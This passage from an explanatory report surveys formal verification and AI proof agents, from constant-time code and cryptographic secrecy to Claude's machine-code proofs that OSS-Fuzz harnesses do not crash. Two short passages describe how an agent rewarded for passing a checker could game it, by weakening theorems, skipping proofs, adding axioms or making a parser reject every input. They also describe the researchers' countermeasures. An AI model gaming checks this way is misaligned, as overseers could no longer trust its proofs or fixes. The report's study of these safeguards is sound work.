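| Passes through the loop | 0 | 2 |
| Answer | false | false |

The public input and the answer are the same in both runs, but run B takes longer because its first two characters match. The two runs take different branches, so the program is not constant-time.

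An attacker can use this to find the password one character at a time. They try every possible first character, keep the one that takes longest to reject, then do the same for the next position. With eight characters from an alphabet of 95, there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ possible passwords, but this attack needs at most 760 different guesses. In practice the attacker may have to repeat each guess to average out noise in the timing.

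MITRE's *CWE-208*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers flaws that leak information through timing. Its examples include a router that stopped checking a password at the first incorrect character, which let remote attackers obtain passwords, and a Java framework whose method of comparing message signatures caused timing differences.

The usual repair compares every character and looks at the outcome only at the end:

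```
d := 0
for i := 0 to n - 1 do
    d := d or (guess[i] xor pass[i])
return (d = 0)
```

The xor of two characters is zero exactly when they are equal, and d collects any differences. This version makes n passes whatever the password is. Both programs satisfy the same functional specification, so proving functional correctness does not distinguish between them.

Code can leak a secret through the memory addresses it uses, even when its branches don't depend on the secret. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) discusses a function that copies part of an array from a secret starting point. The first version uses an if statement to decide whether to copy each element, so its branches reveal the starting point. The second version uses arithmetic instead, but its write position stays at zero until the loop reaches the starting point, so the memory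 addresses reveal it. The final version hides the starting point by touching every output position for every input position, which takes many more steps.

Constant-time execution is a demanding property, but it is easier to verify than many other properties of pairs of runs. Secrets may not affect branches, so both runs have to follow the same path, and a program that combines them needs only about as many paths as the original. Almeida and colleagues used this to build a fully automatic tool and applied it to code from OpenSSL and other libraries. The tool checks the code after most compiler optimisations, since a compiler can undo a programmer's precautions.

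Even so, major AI-assisted projects in 2026 did not prove this property. Ho and colleagues left it out of scope, and Microsoft relies on fuzzing and other analysis of the compiled code instead. Philipp used two automatic testing tools. Even a proof would cover only the leaks included in its model, and processors can have others.

### Secrecy in cryptography

Encryption does not fit the noninterference formula because the encrypted text, which everyone on the network can see, depends on the secret message. Cryptographers therefore define secrecy by what an attacker can work out from the encrypted text, and they use two models of the attacker.

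In the *symbolic model*, also called the Dolev–Yao model, messages are expressions rather than strings of bits. For example, senc(m, k) stands for message m encrypted with key k. The attacker controls the network and can read, block, redirect and alter messages, or build new ones from known parts. Ciphers are perfect. The only way to open an encrypted message is the rule

sdec(senc(m, k), k) = m

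so an attacker without k learns nothing about m. Secrecy means that no trace ends with the attacker knowing m. This is a property of single runs, which makes automatic proofs more practical.

*From Specs to Apps* (Said et al., 2026) uses the symbolic prover Tamarin on models of Signal and WhatsApp. It proves that the first shared key stays secret and that the parties authenticate each other, under stated assumptions about which keys an attacker has stolen.

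Messaging protocols also aim for *forward secrecy*, so that stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages, and *post-compromise security*, so that a conversation can become secret again after a theft. Signal's method of constantly replacing keys is designed to provide both. But the models built by Said and colleagues reproduce a known counterexample in which the app's session management prevents a whole conversation from regaining its security. Said and colleagues also warn that a guarantee about a model does not automatically carry over to the app. The AI-written proofs about Signal's code address that gap.

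The *computational model* treats messages as bits and the attacker as any algorithm that runs within a time limit. Perfect secrecy is too much to ask here, because an attacker who tries N of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys has a chance of N/2¹²⁸ of finding the right one. The definition instead limits the chance of success. In a standard version, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length. A coin toss b decides which one to encrypt, and the attacker sees the result and makes a guess b′. The cipher is secure if every efficient attacker satisfies

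|Pr[b′ = b] − ½| ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. This resembles noninterference, because two runs with different secrets must look alike. But they only need to look alike to an observer with limited time, and a tiny difference is acceptable.

The proof is usually a *reduction*, which shows how to turn any successful attacker into an algorithm for a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. If the problem turns out to be easy, the guarantee is lost.

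The symbolic model can miss attacks that the computational model covers. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the message, so an attacker could alter a payment without knowing the key. The symbolic decryption rule above does not account for this attack. Computational proofs can cover it, but they are harder to automate because they have to reason about probability and running time.

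### Availability

A program that never answers can satisfy every secrecy property above. Availability is the requirement that it does answer. Clarkson and Schneider write the basic version as

for every request at step i, there is a response to it at some step j > i

The requirement that every request eventually receives a response is a liveness property. No finite run can violate it, because the response might still come. It also sets no deadline, so a response after any finite delay satisfies it.

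Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property, but the machine model must then include time. For seL4, Klein and colleagues analysed the compiled kernel to find an upper limit on its execution time. A limit on the average response time over all runs is harder still to prove, because no fixed number of runs is enough to determine whether the program meets it.

Availability also depends on the environment. In the symbolic model, the attacker can discard every message, so nobody can prove that a message will arrive without assuming that the network sometimes delivers messages.

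### Two meanings of "intractable"

When people call verification intractable, they may mean that it takes too much human work, that no algorithm can do it in general, or that none can do it in a reasonable time. AI proof writing reduces the human work. It does not remove general limits such as Rice's theorem, but those limits still allow proofs about particular programs.

Code size is mainly a problem of labour. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* takes seL4 as its reference and assumes that effort grows with the square of the code's size. A program of n lines would then need

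20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years

which is 2,000 person-years for 100,000 lines. On this assumption, making proof writing 100 times faster would only make it possible to verify programs ten times as large. The square rule is uncertain, and the cost of a given proof is not fixed either. Ho and colleagues first needed about six months to verify one part of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent could formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Their tools improved over the same period, so AI does not account for all of the gain.

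Machine-level detail also adds work, because a proof may have to show repeatedly that writing to one part of memory leaves the others unchanged. It can also make proofs too hard for automatic solvers in practice, since a statement about 64 bits has 2⁶⁴ cases. In Philipp's project, the solvers were too slow to prove a fact about rearranging an 8-by-8 grid of bits in the AES code, but the agent found a proof of it in Isabelle.

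Concurrency, where several threads run at once and share memory, greatly increases the number of cases a proof must cover. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in more than five trillion. Iris, a framework for Rocq, lets people state rules for the shared memory and prove that each thread follows them, without listing the interleavings. Proving a single difficult lemma this way can take an expert days.

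In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) used Claude Code to prove all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries, with no human help on the proofs. This is strong evidence that AI can take over the labour of writing proofs. But people had already designed the framework and stated the lemmas, and the model may have seen some of the public human proofs in training. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* expresses less confidence that AI can solve the conceptual problems of concurrency, and notes that the multicore version of seL4 is still unverified.

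AI does not remove the general limits on what can be proved. If a program leaks information, no correct proof of noninterference exists, and an agent that keeps failing may be unable to tell whether the property is false or just hard to prove. Cryptography also depends on some problems being infeasible for every algorithm, including AI. An unconditional proof that ordinary public-key encryption is secure in the computational model would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Philipp briefly asked his agent to prove that conjecture, and it was the only task in his project that he abandoned.

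## How AI agents find proofs, and how often they succeed

Proof agents, such as the one that proved Iris's lemmas, use the proof assistant's output to repair steps that fail. Without this feedback, a model has to get every step right the first time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete about 60% of ten-step proofs but only 8% of fifty-step proofs.

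### The loop

A proof assistant keeps a *proof state*, which lists the statements still to prove (the goals) and the facts available for proving them (the hypotheses). The user changes the state with commands called *tactics*. For example, one tactic splits a goal into cases, and another applies a known lemma, replacing the goal with the lemma's conditions. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

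A proof agent repeats the following steps:

1. Read the goal and the hypotheses, and look up any unfamiliar definitions.
2. Search the project for lemmas that might apply.
3. Write a proof, or split the goal into smaller lemmas.
4. Run the proof assistant.
5. Read the error message or the remaining goals.
6. Decide how much of the proof to keep, and revise the rest.

*ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Rocq that needs only four tools. Three of them show the proof state at any point in the proof, look up lemmas and definitions, and read the source file. The fourth keeps the first n lines of the proof and replaces the rest. Before each tool call, the model writes a short note about what went wrong and what it intends to do. It cannot change the statement it has to prove or use commands that skip a proof.

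Rocq's ordinary error messages identify the line that failed but often omit the goals and hypotheses an agent needs at that point, and Rocq stops at the first error. The system in *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovers the proof state by rerunning the proof with a query just before the faulty line. It also temporarily marks the failed branch as proved so that Rocq continues to later branches. If several branches fail in similar ways, the model can infer that the case split above them was a mistake.

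### One lemma, two attempts

Afonso and colleagues trace their agent's work on a lemma about a C program that goes through an array t. The lemma says that the elements up to position i fit in 32 bits. With shorter names than in the original, the hypotheses are:

- H_inv: for every k with 0 < k < i, −2147483648 ≤ t[k] ≤ 2147483647
- H_i: t[i] is a signed 32-bit integer, written is_sint32
- 0 < j and j ≤ i

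The goal is −2147483648 ≤ t[j] ≤ 2147483647. H_inv is the loop invariant, and the agent first tried to apply it directly:

```
apply H_inv.
- assumption.
- lia.
```

The first line replaces the goal with the invariant's two conditions, 0 < j and j < i. The tactic "assumption" finds 0 < j among the hypotheses. The tactic "lia", which handles simple arithmetic on whole numbers, then tries to prove j < i but fails because the hypotheses imply only that j ≤ i.

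Rocq's reply showed j < i as the remaining goal. No cleverer tactic could have proved it, since j may equal i. The agent went back and treated that case separately:

```
assert (j < i \/ j = i) as [H_lt | H_eq] by lia.
- apply H_inv; assumption.
- rewrite H_eq. unfold is_sint32 in H_i. lia.
```

The first line establishes that j < i or j = i. If j < i, the invariant applies and both its conditions are now hypotheses. If j = i, the goal is about t[i], which H_i covers.

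The proof needed one repair. The agent first ended the case j = i with "assumption", which failed because H_i has the name is_sint32 where the goal has inequalities. The agent looked up the definition of is_sint32, −2147483648 ≤ x < 2147483648, and replaced only the failed step. For whole numbers, x < 2147483648 means the same as x ≤ 2147483647, so lia could finish the proof, and Rocq accepted it.

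An earlier agent, AutoRocq, also found the split into two cases. But when j = i, it kept rewriting the array's address instead of unfolding is_sint32, until it used up its budget. In more than half of the tasks that only ProofCoder solved, AutoRocq had tried the same key steps as ProofCoder. When Afonso and colleagues made their agent start again after every error instead of keeping the good part of the failed proof, its success rate on 200 lemmas fell from 60% to 40.5%.

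### Splitting a goal into lemmas

Some goals are too large to prove directly, and the agent has to invent lemmas that nobody has stated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a model to do this in Lean. For a goal G, the model proposes lemmas L₁ to Lₖ together with a proof that

L₁ and L₂ and … and Lₖ together imply G

Lean checks the proof that the lemmas imply the theorem before the model tries to prove the lemmas themselves. A false lemma can pass this check because it can imply anything, so the system also tests each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole set if it finds a counterexample.

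A split is useful only if the lemmas are easier than the goal. Li and colleagues estimate the difficulty d of a statement by counting its logical and program operators, and they score each split by

S = v × max(1 − D/d(G), 0)

Here v is 1 if the split passes both checks and 0 otherwise, and D is a smoothed version of the largest difficulty among the lemmas. In the paper's example, a function has to find the one number that appears only once in a list. The first lemma is that filtering the list for that number leaves one element, and the second is that filtering for any other number in the list leaves two. The goal has 18 operators and the lemmas have 7 and 8, so D is at least 8 and S is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56.

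Counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty, but it predicted success well. On one benchmark, if we compare a task the system proved with one it did not, the proved task has the better score about 90% of the time.

### Leaving the proof to a solver

With an automated verifier, the agent writes only the specification and the invariants, and the solver attempts the rest of the proof. If the solver fails, the agent can strengthen an invariant or add an *assertion*, an intermediate fact for the solver to prove first and then use.

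Solvers are usually faster, but an agent has few options when a solver times out. Li and colleagues chose Lean over Dafny and Verus because Lean shows the remaining goals and gives detailed error messages, which help a model revise its proof.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 500 real software issues. It used two verifiers that rely on a solver, Nagini (for Python) and Velvet (built in Lean). It also used Lean on its own, with an agent writing the proofs. When given a correct specification, Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well with all three tools, passing 95.0% of the tasks with Nagini, 94.0% with Velvet and 93.6% with plain Lean.

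### Training with the checker's verdict

A model can learn to write proofs by imitating existing ones. He et al. replayed human proofs from seL4 in Isabelle and recorded each proof state and the step the human took next. This gave them 181,887 examples, which they used to train two small models. Combined with a search, the models proved almost none of the seL4 theorems in a test before this training and between 57% and 60% after it.

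In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added explanations to the human proofs. They used a language model to describe what each step did and why, which produced about 200,000 examples. They then trained a second copy of the model on these examples to write proofs and explanations together.

Imitation depends on a supply of human proofs. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good results. The proof checker can provide the reward automatically: r = 1 if it accepts the proof and r = 0 if it does not. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training procedure compares each reward with the average:

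Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Training then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the successful attempt has A ≈ 2.65 and each failure has A ≈ −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is a serious drawback for hard theorems, because an almost complete proof gets the same reward as nonsense.

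Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined reinforcement learning with search to solve olympiad problems in Lean. The company's AlphaProof Code agents later wrote the proofs about Signal's code.

Li and colleagues worked around the lack of partial credit by rewarding splits with the score S, which requires Lean to accept the split but also measures how much simpler the lemmas are. They taught the model to prove the lemmas by training it on successful proofs, either its own or a stronger model's. The lemmas from successful splits became new, easier training problems.

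Reinforcement learning added only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points to the success rate on one benchmark, and Li and colleagues had the resources for only one training run. Most of the system's performance came from the search and earlier training on about 432,000 examples generated with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided using the checker's verdict as the only reward, so this result does not show that the verdict is a weak reward in general.

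Rewarding an agent for passing the checker also rewards any shortcut that passes. The agent could change the theorem into an easier one, use a command that skips the proof, or add the desired result as an axiom elsewhere in the project. Zhou and colleagues check for all three before they count a proof as successful. An agent could also exploit a soundness bug in the checker, and these tests would not necessarily catch that.

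### How often they succeed

The main studies from 2026 used different tasks and gave their systems different amounts of help:

| Study | Tasks | System | Proved | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | About 2,800 seL4 theorems | Small trained model with tree search and solvers | 77.6% | 40.3%, Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool |
| Zhang and colleagues | 660 seL4 theorems | Small trained model, up to 256 attempts | 51.7% | None on the same theorems |
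| Zhou and colleagues | 93 theorems from Rocq projects | RAIN, one attempt | 90.3% | 65.6%, PALM with up to 40 attempts |
| Afonso and colleagues | 200 lemmas from C programs | ProofCoder with GPT-6 Sol | 60.0% | 47.0%, AutoRocq with the same model |
| Afonso and colleagues | 80 lemmas from Linux kernel code | ProofCoder with GPT-6 Sol | 60.0% | 47.5%, AutoRocq with the same model |
| Li and colleagues | 427 programs in Lean | Small trained model that splits goals | 62.0% | 23.8%, BFS-Prover-V2 |
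| Ma and colleagues | 500 software issues | Claude Opus 4.8 with a correct specification | 94–95% | 84–85% with the agent's own specification |

#### Lemmas from seL4

AI systems quickly got better at proving seL4 theorems. Zhang and colleagues report that in an earlier study, Selene, GPT-4 proved 27% of 340 selected seL4 theorems. Another early system, FVEL, proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8%. The 2026 studies used different theorems, so the percentages give only a rough idea of the improvement.

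He and colleagues use a *tree search*. At each proof state, their model generates 128 possible next steps. Isabelle tries them, and the system repairs some of the steps that fail, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma name with a similar real one. It then discards duplicate states and those with a counterexample, and continues from the most promising states that remain. If the search runs out of budget, Sledgehammer passes the best remaining goals to automatic solvers.

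The 77.6% success rate overstates how much of the proof work the system could do. It did best on theorems with short proofs, so the theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs of all the theorems tested. The 77.6% figure is also slightly uncertain, because He and colleagues report 2,167 proved theorems and 692 failures, which would give a rate closer to 76%.

The system can also help with theorems that it cannot prove alone. In a simulation, He and colleagues supplied the beginning of each human proof and asked the system to finish it. They estimate that this would save 71% of the human effort on average. But this assumes that every line of proof is equally hard, and the first few lines, which the human writes, may contain the main idea.

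Zhang and colleagues tested their model on theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proofs. It proved 43% of the 233 theorems in the confidentiality category, but only 28% of the 46 theorems about refinement to C. Unlike an agent, the model wrote each proof in one go, without feedback from Isabelle. But it received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. On 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this material and 24 without it. In a new project, there would be no human proof to show which lemmas to supply.

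All of seL4's proofs are public, so the models could have memorised some of them. Zhang and colleagues found that 94% of their successful proofs differed from the human versions. Similarity was also low in the study by He and colleagues, especially for longer proofs. These results make simple copying unlikely, but the models may still have learned useful patterns from the originals.

#### Rocq projects and C programs

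Zhou and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly. They took 100 theorems from Parcas, a Rocq project first uploaded about five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model they used. Their agent succeeded in 93.3% of its attempts, so it did not depend on having seen the project.

The study also found that general-purpose coding agents were almost as good as RAIN, its specialised agent. On 100 theorems, OpenAI's Codex succeeded in 94.7% of attempts using GPT-5.4, compared with 92.7% for RAIN using the same model. RAIN's main advantage was that it cost 17% less than Codex and, with the DeepSeek model, 49% less than Claude Code.

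A year earlier, general coding agents needed much more help. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from 2025, describes an attempt to use Claude Code to formalise a research paper about concurrent programs in the Lean proof assistant. The author directed the agent step by step and got about halfway through the plan, producing some 2,500 lines of Lean. The author was surprised that it worked at all, but thought the project had probably taken longer than doing it by hand.

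Afonso and colleagues report lower success rates than Zhou and colleagues, but their results are harder to interpret. Tools generated the lemmas from annotated C programs, and nobody knows how many can be proved. Afonso and colleagues also chose the 200 largest lemmas from one collection and limited each attempt to 30 minutes. With GPT-6 Sol, an attempt on these lemmas cost about eight cents, roughly half as much as with AutoRocq.

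Their comparison also shows that the success rate depends heavily on the underlying model. AutoRocq proved 35% of the 200 lemmas with GPT-4.1, 43% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% with GPT-6 Sol. With GPT-6 Sol, ProofCoder's better agent design added another 13 percentage points.

#### Small programs and real software issues

Li and colleagues tested their system on 427 programs from programming exercises and textbook algorithms. It proved 265 of them correct, and its proofs averaged between 130 and 167 lines. Random testing found counterexamples for another 47, showing that those programs do not satisfy their specifications. The system therefore proved about 70% of the 380 programs for which testing found no counterexample.

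The comparison with other provers favours Li and colleagues' system because it could search repeatedly and use Lean's feedback, while most of the others made 128 independent attempts. However, splitting goals also helped when the researchers kept the model the same, raising the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an ordinary open model, from 20.1% to 44.9% on one benchmark.

Ma and colleagues took their tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports from real Python projects. The agent had to correct the Python code, translate the corrected code into the verifier's language, and prove that the translation met the specification. An attempt passed only if the corrected Python also satisfied hidden tests and at least two of three AI judges agreed that the translation matched it.

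These proofs cover only the changed code. The functions it calls appear as axioms, which the researchers tested but did not prove. The results still suggest that proof writing was rarely the obstacle. When the agent had a correct specification, requiring a proof and the judges' approval in addition to passing the hidden tests lowered the average pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Where agents still fail

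Long proofs remain difficult. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, RAIN succeeded in 95.7% of attempts when the human proof had at most 30 steps, but in only 51.8% when it was longer. The longer group had only 11 theorems, and RAIN proved nine of them within ten attempts. The study by He and colleagues had a larger sample of 393 theorems with human proofs of more than ten lines, and about 20% of them were proved. About 96% of the failed searches went more than ten steps deep before running out of budget, which suggests that choosing one plausible step at a time is not enough to plan a proof.

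Finding the right lemma is another common problem. He et al. examined 7.77 million steps that their model suggested for theorems it failed to prove. Isabelle rejected about 70% of them, and 61% of those rejections occurred because the model used an unavailable name, usually a lemma name. The right lemma may exist in a distant file under a name the model cannot predict.

Better retrieval helps with this. He and colleagues tried an ordinary DeepSeek model on 200 seL4 theorems and added one kind of help at a time:

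| System | Proved |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 5.5% |
| With tree search | 12.5% |
| With tree search and retrieval of similar steps and lemmas | 33.0% |
| With all of these and Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Their own trained model, with tree search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrieving proofs by matching words misses useful examples, because two proofs can follow the same pattern with different names. Its system looks for earlier proofs in which the goals changed in a similar way. On seL4, it improved on earlier methods by up to 26 percentage points.

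Agents also split goals badly. In the study by Li and colleagues, 45% to 59% of proposed splits failed because Lean could not confirm that the lemmas implied the goal, and 32% to 46% of runs included at least one false lemma. The checks keep the agent from wasting time on these splits, but they don't show it how to find a better one.

Sometimes a goal is false, and searching for counterexamples can then save effort. For one seL4 theorem about adding signed numbers, the model suggested 8,445 steps. The system found that 44% led to duplicate states and that 52% of the remaining states had counterexamples, so it could ignore about three-quarters of the suggestions. But failing to find a counterexample does not show that a statement is true.

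The hardest mistakes to notice are in the definitions. In the Galois project, the agent sometimes misunderstood a concept and wrote definitions that Lean accepted but that did not mean what the author intended. It also recorded the misunderstanding in comments that it later relied on. These errors were rare, but finding them required expert knowledge. Correcting them took so long that they were the main reason the author thought the project would have been quicker by hand.

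### A processor proof under human direction

People can avoid some of these failures by choosing the definitions and main lemmas themselves. Lee and Kang (2026) divided the work this way for a hardware proof in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*. They designed the processor, the initial specifications and the invariants, and language model agents wrote most of the proofs in Rocq.

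Modern processors often run instructions out of order, so that one instruction can proceed while another waits for data. Programs nevertheless rely on a specification that describes each core as running one instruction at a time. Lee and Kang's theorem is

for every n: n cores + memory ⊑ RISC-V specification

The symbol ⊑ means "refines", as in the seL4 proof, so the specification permits everything the processor can do. The theorem covers any number of cores, any program the design supports, and executions of any length.

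Suppose x and y are both 0, and one core writes 1 to x and then 1 to y. Another core reads y and then x. It may read y = 1 and x = 0, because the hardware can carry out the second read before the first. The specification allows this result. But if x and y are the same memory location, the second core must not read 1 and then 0, since the location would appear to return to its old value. The processor detects reads that may have happened too early, discards their results and repeats the reads. The proof has to show that this mechanism always works, whatever the other cores do.

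Lee and Kang made the problem manageable by defining a simple core that runs instructions in order. They then split the theorem into two parts:

1. The real core refines the simple core.
2. Any number of simple cores with shared memory refine the RISC-V specification.

The proof about out-of-order execution now covers only one core, and the proof about several cores covers only simple ones. Another intermediate design, which keeps all unfinished instructions in a single ordered list, makes the first proof easier.

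Lee and Kang describe this as the first proof of its kind for a processor design that engineers can turn into a circuit. The result is also evidence that agents can contribute to a large, connected proof as well as prove separate benchmark lemmas, at least when experts divide up the large proof. The theorem assumes that memory behaves correctly, so it does not cover caches. The design also leaves out register renaming and the ability to run several instructions per cycle, both standard in fast commercial processors.

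## Proving that existing open-source libraries do not crash

Lee and Kang first wrote a formal specification of their processor. Few open-source libraries have one, but many have fuzzing harnesses, small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to the library. In a study from October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem turned such harnesses into theorems. Claude then proved that 239 of the harnesses, from 123 libraries, do not crash on any input smaller than 64 MB. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

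### From a test to a theorem

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Each project supplies harnesses with a standard entry point, a function that receives a block of bytes and its length. A harness for a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, might look like this:

```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
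    value *v = parse(data, size);
    if (v != NULL) release(v);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with millions of different inputs and reports any that make it crash. The harness tests only for crashes, not whether the parser's answer is right. The corresponding theorem states that the program does not crash on any input, however malformed, rather than only on the inputs tried so far.

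Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps. A compiler first combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. A tool then joins this program to Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and automatically generates a statement of this form:

for every input under 64 MB, every memory layout and every operating system response in the model, the program exits normally

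Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it. The statement requires the program to exit, so unlike Hoare's triples, it rules out endless loops.

Some harnesses check more than survival. A harness for a compression library often compresses the input, decompresses the result and stops with an error if the two ends differ. A proof that this harness never fails therefore also proves that

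decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every x under the limit. This is a useful guarantee, though a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it too.

### What counts as a crash

Many memory errors do not crash a program on ordinary hardware. Heartbleed, for example, leaked data while the server kept running. If "crash" had its everyday meaning, a program proved never to crash could still leak data in this way.

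OSS-Fuzz compiles C and C++ code with two tools that turn silent errors into crashes, and Anthropic and Theorem did the same. AddressSanitizer puts a strip of forbidden bytes around each buffer and inserts a check before each read and write. The program stops if it touches a forbidden byte or memory that it has already released. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer adds checks for operations whose result the C language leaves undefined, such as a signed addition that overflows. A proof that none of these checks ever fails is a proof of memory safety, as the two tools define it.

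Their definition is slightly too permissive. An access can jump over the forbidden strip and land in another buffer that is in use, and AddressSanitizer does not detect it. A fuzzer can miss real bugs this way. The problem matters less for a theorem about all inputs, because some other input will often make the same faulty instruction land in the forbidden strip, which makes the theorem false.

### Why the proofs are about machine code

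The proofs from Anthropic and Theorem are about the instructions that the processor runs. Unlike the seL4 and CompCert proofs, their theorems don't mention the source code.

Verifying the compiled program means that nobody needs to trust the compiler, and that one machine model works for every programming language and for hand-written assembly. Leip (2026) adds in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a processor model can be simpler than a complete model of a source language. Developers also don't have to rewrite old code in a language made for verification, because the method starts from a finished program (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

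The disadvantage is that compilation removes most of the structure that makes a program understandable. For example, a compiler might translate the loop that copies n bytes from src to dst into these instructions:

```
loop: bgeu t0, a2, done    # leave the loop if i >= n
      add  t1, a1, t0      # t1 := address of src[i]
      lbu  t2, 0(t1)       # t2 := the byte stored there
      add  t1, a0, t0      # t1 := address of dst[i]
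      sb   t2, 0(t1)       # store the byte
      addi t0, t0, 1       # i := i + 1
      j    loop
```

At the machine level, the program uses registers, such as t0 and a1, that hold 64-bit numbers, and it has no arrays. The machine model defines how each instruction changes the registers, the memory and the position in the program. The source-level proof had to show that i < m before each read, where m is the length of the message. The machine-level proof must show that t1 holds an address inside the message, which includes showing that the addition did not wrap around past 2⁶⁴.

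The invariant also gets longer, because it must state that t0 holds i, that a0, a1 and a2 still hold the two addresses and n, and that the bytes stored so far have not overwritten anything the program needs later, such as the return address. AddressSanitizer's checks add more instructions before each access. The work is long but not difficult, so it suits a proof agent better than a person.

Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal also concern machine code, as Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, explain, though for Arm processors.

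### Very long proofs of a modest property

OpenNET reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, about 900 times the length of the first seL4 proof. The proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. For code the size of the JSON library cJSON, about 4,000 lines, a proof of that length would have about 150 lines per line of code, compared with about 27 for seL4.

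The seL4 proof also established functional correctness, a much stronger property than the absence of crashes. Part of the difference in proof length arises because a statically linked program includes its own copy of every library routine it uses, so the proof must cover those routines, the start-up code and the sanitizers' checks as well as the library being verified. Claude also had little reason to keep the proofs short, because people do not have to read them.

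People still have to examine the trusted base. According to Lim and colleagues, it consists of the harness, the exact wording of the theorem, Rocq's proof checker and the platform it runs on, and the model of RISC-V and Linux that all 239 theorems share.

Shared code can save much more effort than shared models. The programs all use musl, a small version of the standard C library, so the same routines for copying memory or comparing strings recur across them. A proof about such a routine could in principle serve for every program that contains it, as could a proof about a larger component that several projects use. Lim and colleagues say that the reuse of proofs across shared dependencies and the number of tokens the language model consumes are among the things that still need improvement.

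### How a stuck proof exposes a bug

The proof of the copying loop failed without the length check because nothing guaranteed that i < m. A proof agent gets stuck in the same way when a program's checks do not guarantee that a read stays inside its buffer. The unproved goal describes the state in which the program would fail, where all the checks have passed but the read is still out of bounds.

The agent can then look for an input that leads to this state. If one exists, anyone can confirm the bug by running the program on that input and watching it crash. If none exists, the program is safe at this point, but the agent has to find a stronger invariant. A programmer who gets a false alarm from an ordinary static analyser also has to work out whether any input leads to the reported state, but with much less help.

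Claude found hundreds of bugs this way in libraries that OSS-Fuzz had already been fuzzing. Lim and colleagues report that some of these bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzers seldom try inputs that long, because short ones run faster and have fewer bytes to vary. Input length makes little difference to a proof, because a loop invariant covers any number of passes through the loop.

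One of the bugs, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. According to OpenNET, Claude also found logic errors. The total does not show how many of the bugs an attacker could have exploited, because some crashes only stop a program, and a bug that needs an enormous input is harmless wherever the surrounding software limits input size.

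Claude fixed any bugs it found by changing the library's code. The pipeline then generated a new theorem about the corrected program, which Claude tried to prove. This gave Claude an incentive to cheat, since the easiest way to stop a parser from crashing is to make it reject every input. To guard against this, Lim and colleagues penalised code changes in the scoring, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged and audited all the changes.

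The second precaution uses proof to check the repair. If an agent can prove that the old and new versions behave the same way on every input except those that triggered the bug, the repair cannot have removed anything useful. But proving that a repaired library does not crash protects only people who use the repaired version. Until the project's maintainers accept and release the change, users are still running the version with the bug.

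### Two proofs of correct behaviour

The study also included two attempts to prove more than the absence of crashes. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's standard, RFC 1950. A program that rejected every input would not conform to the standard. For instance, the standard requires the first two bytes of the data, read as one number, to be a multiple of 31. The bytes 120 and 156 give 30,876, which is 31 × 996, so a decoder must accept them as a valid opening, but it must report an error if the second byte is 157.

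The second was an interpreter for part of the Python language. Claude wrote it in Rust and used the automated verifier Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. CPython has no official description of this kind, so the researchers tested the accuracy of theirs by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the rest were known borderline cases.

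The proof's value depends on this comparison, because it connects the formal description to CPython. If the description were wrong about a rare feature of Python, comparing the two on random programs might well not reveal the error.

### What the 239 theorems leave out

The claim that a library "has been proved not to crash" is broader than the theorem behind it. The theorem covers only inputs under 64 MB, though the researchers could raise this limit by generating a new theorem and repeating the proof. It applies to a statically linked program with a fixed memory budget and a single thread, so it does not rule out errors that arise when two threads use the same memory. The proof relies on models of Linux and the processor, so it does not cover hardware faults.

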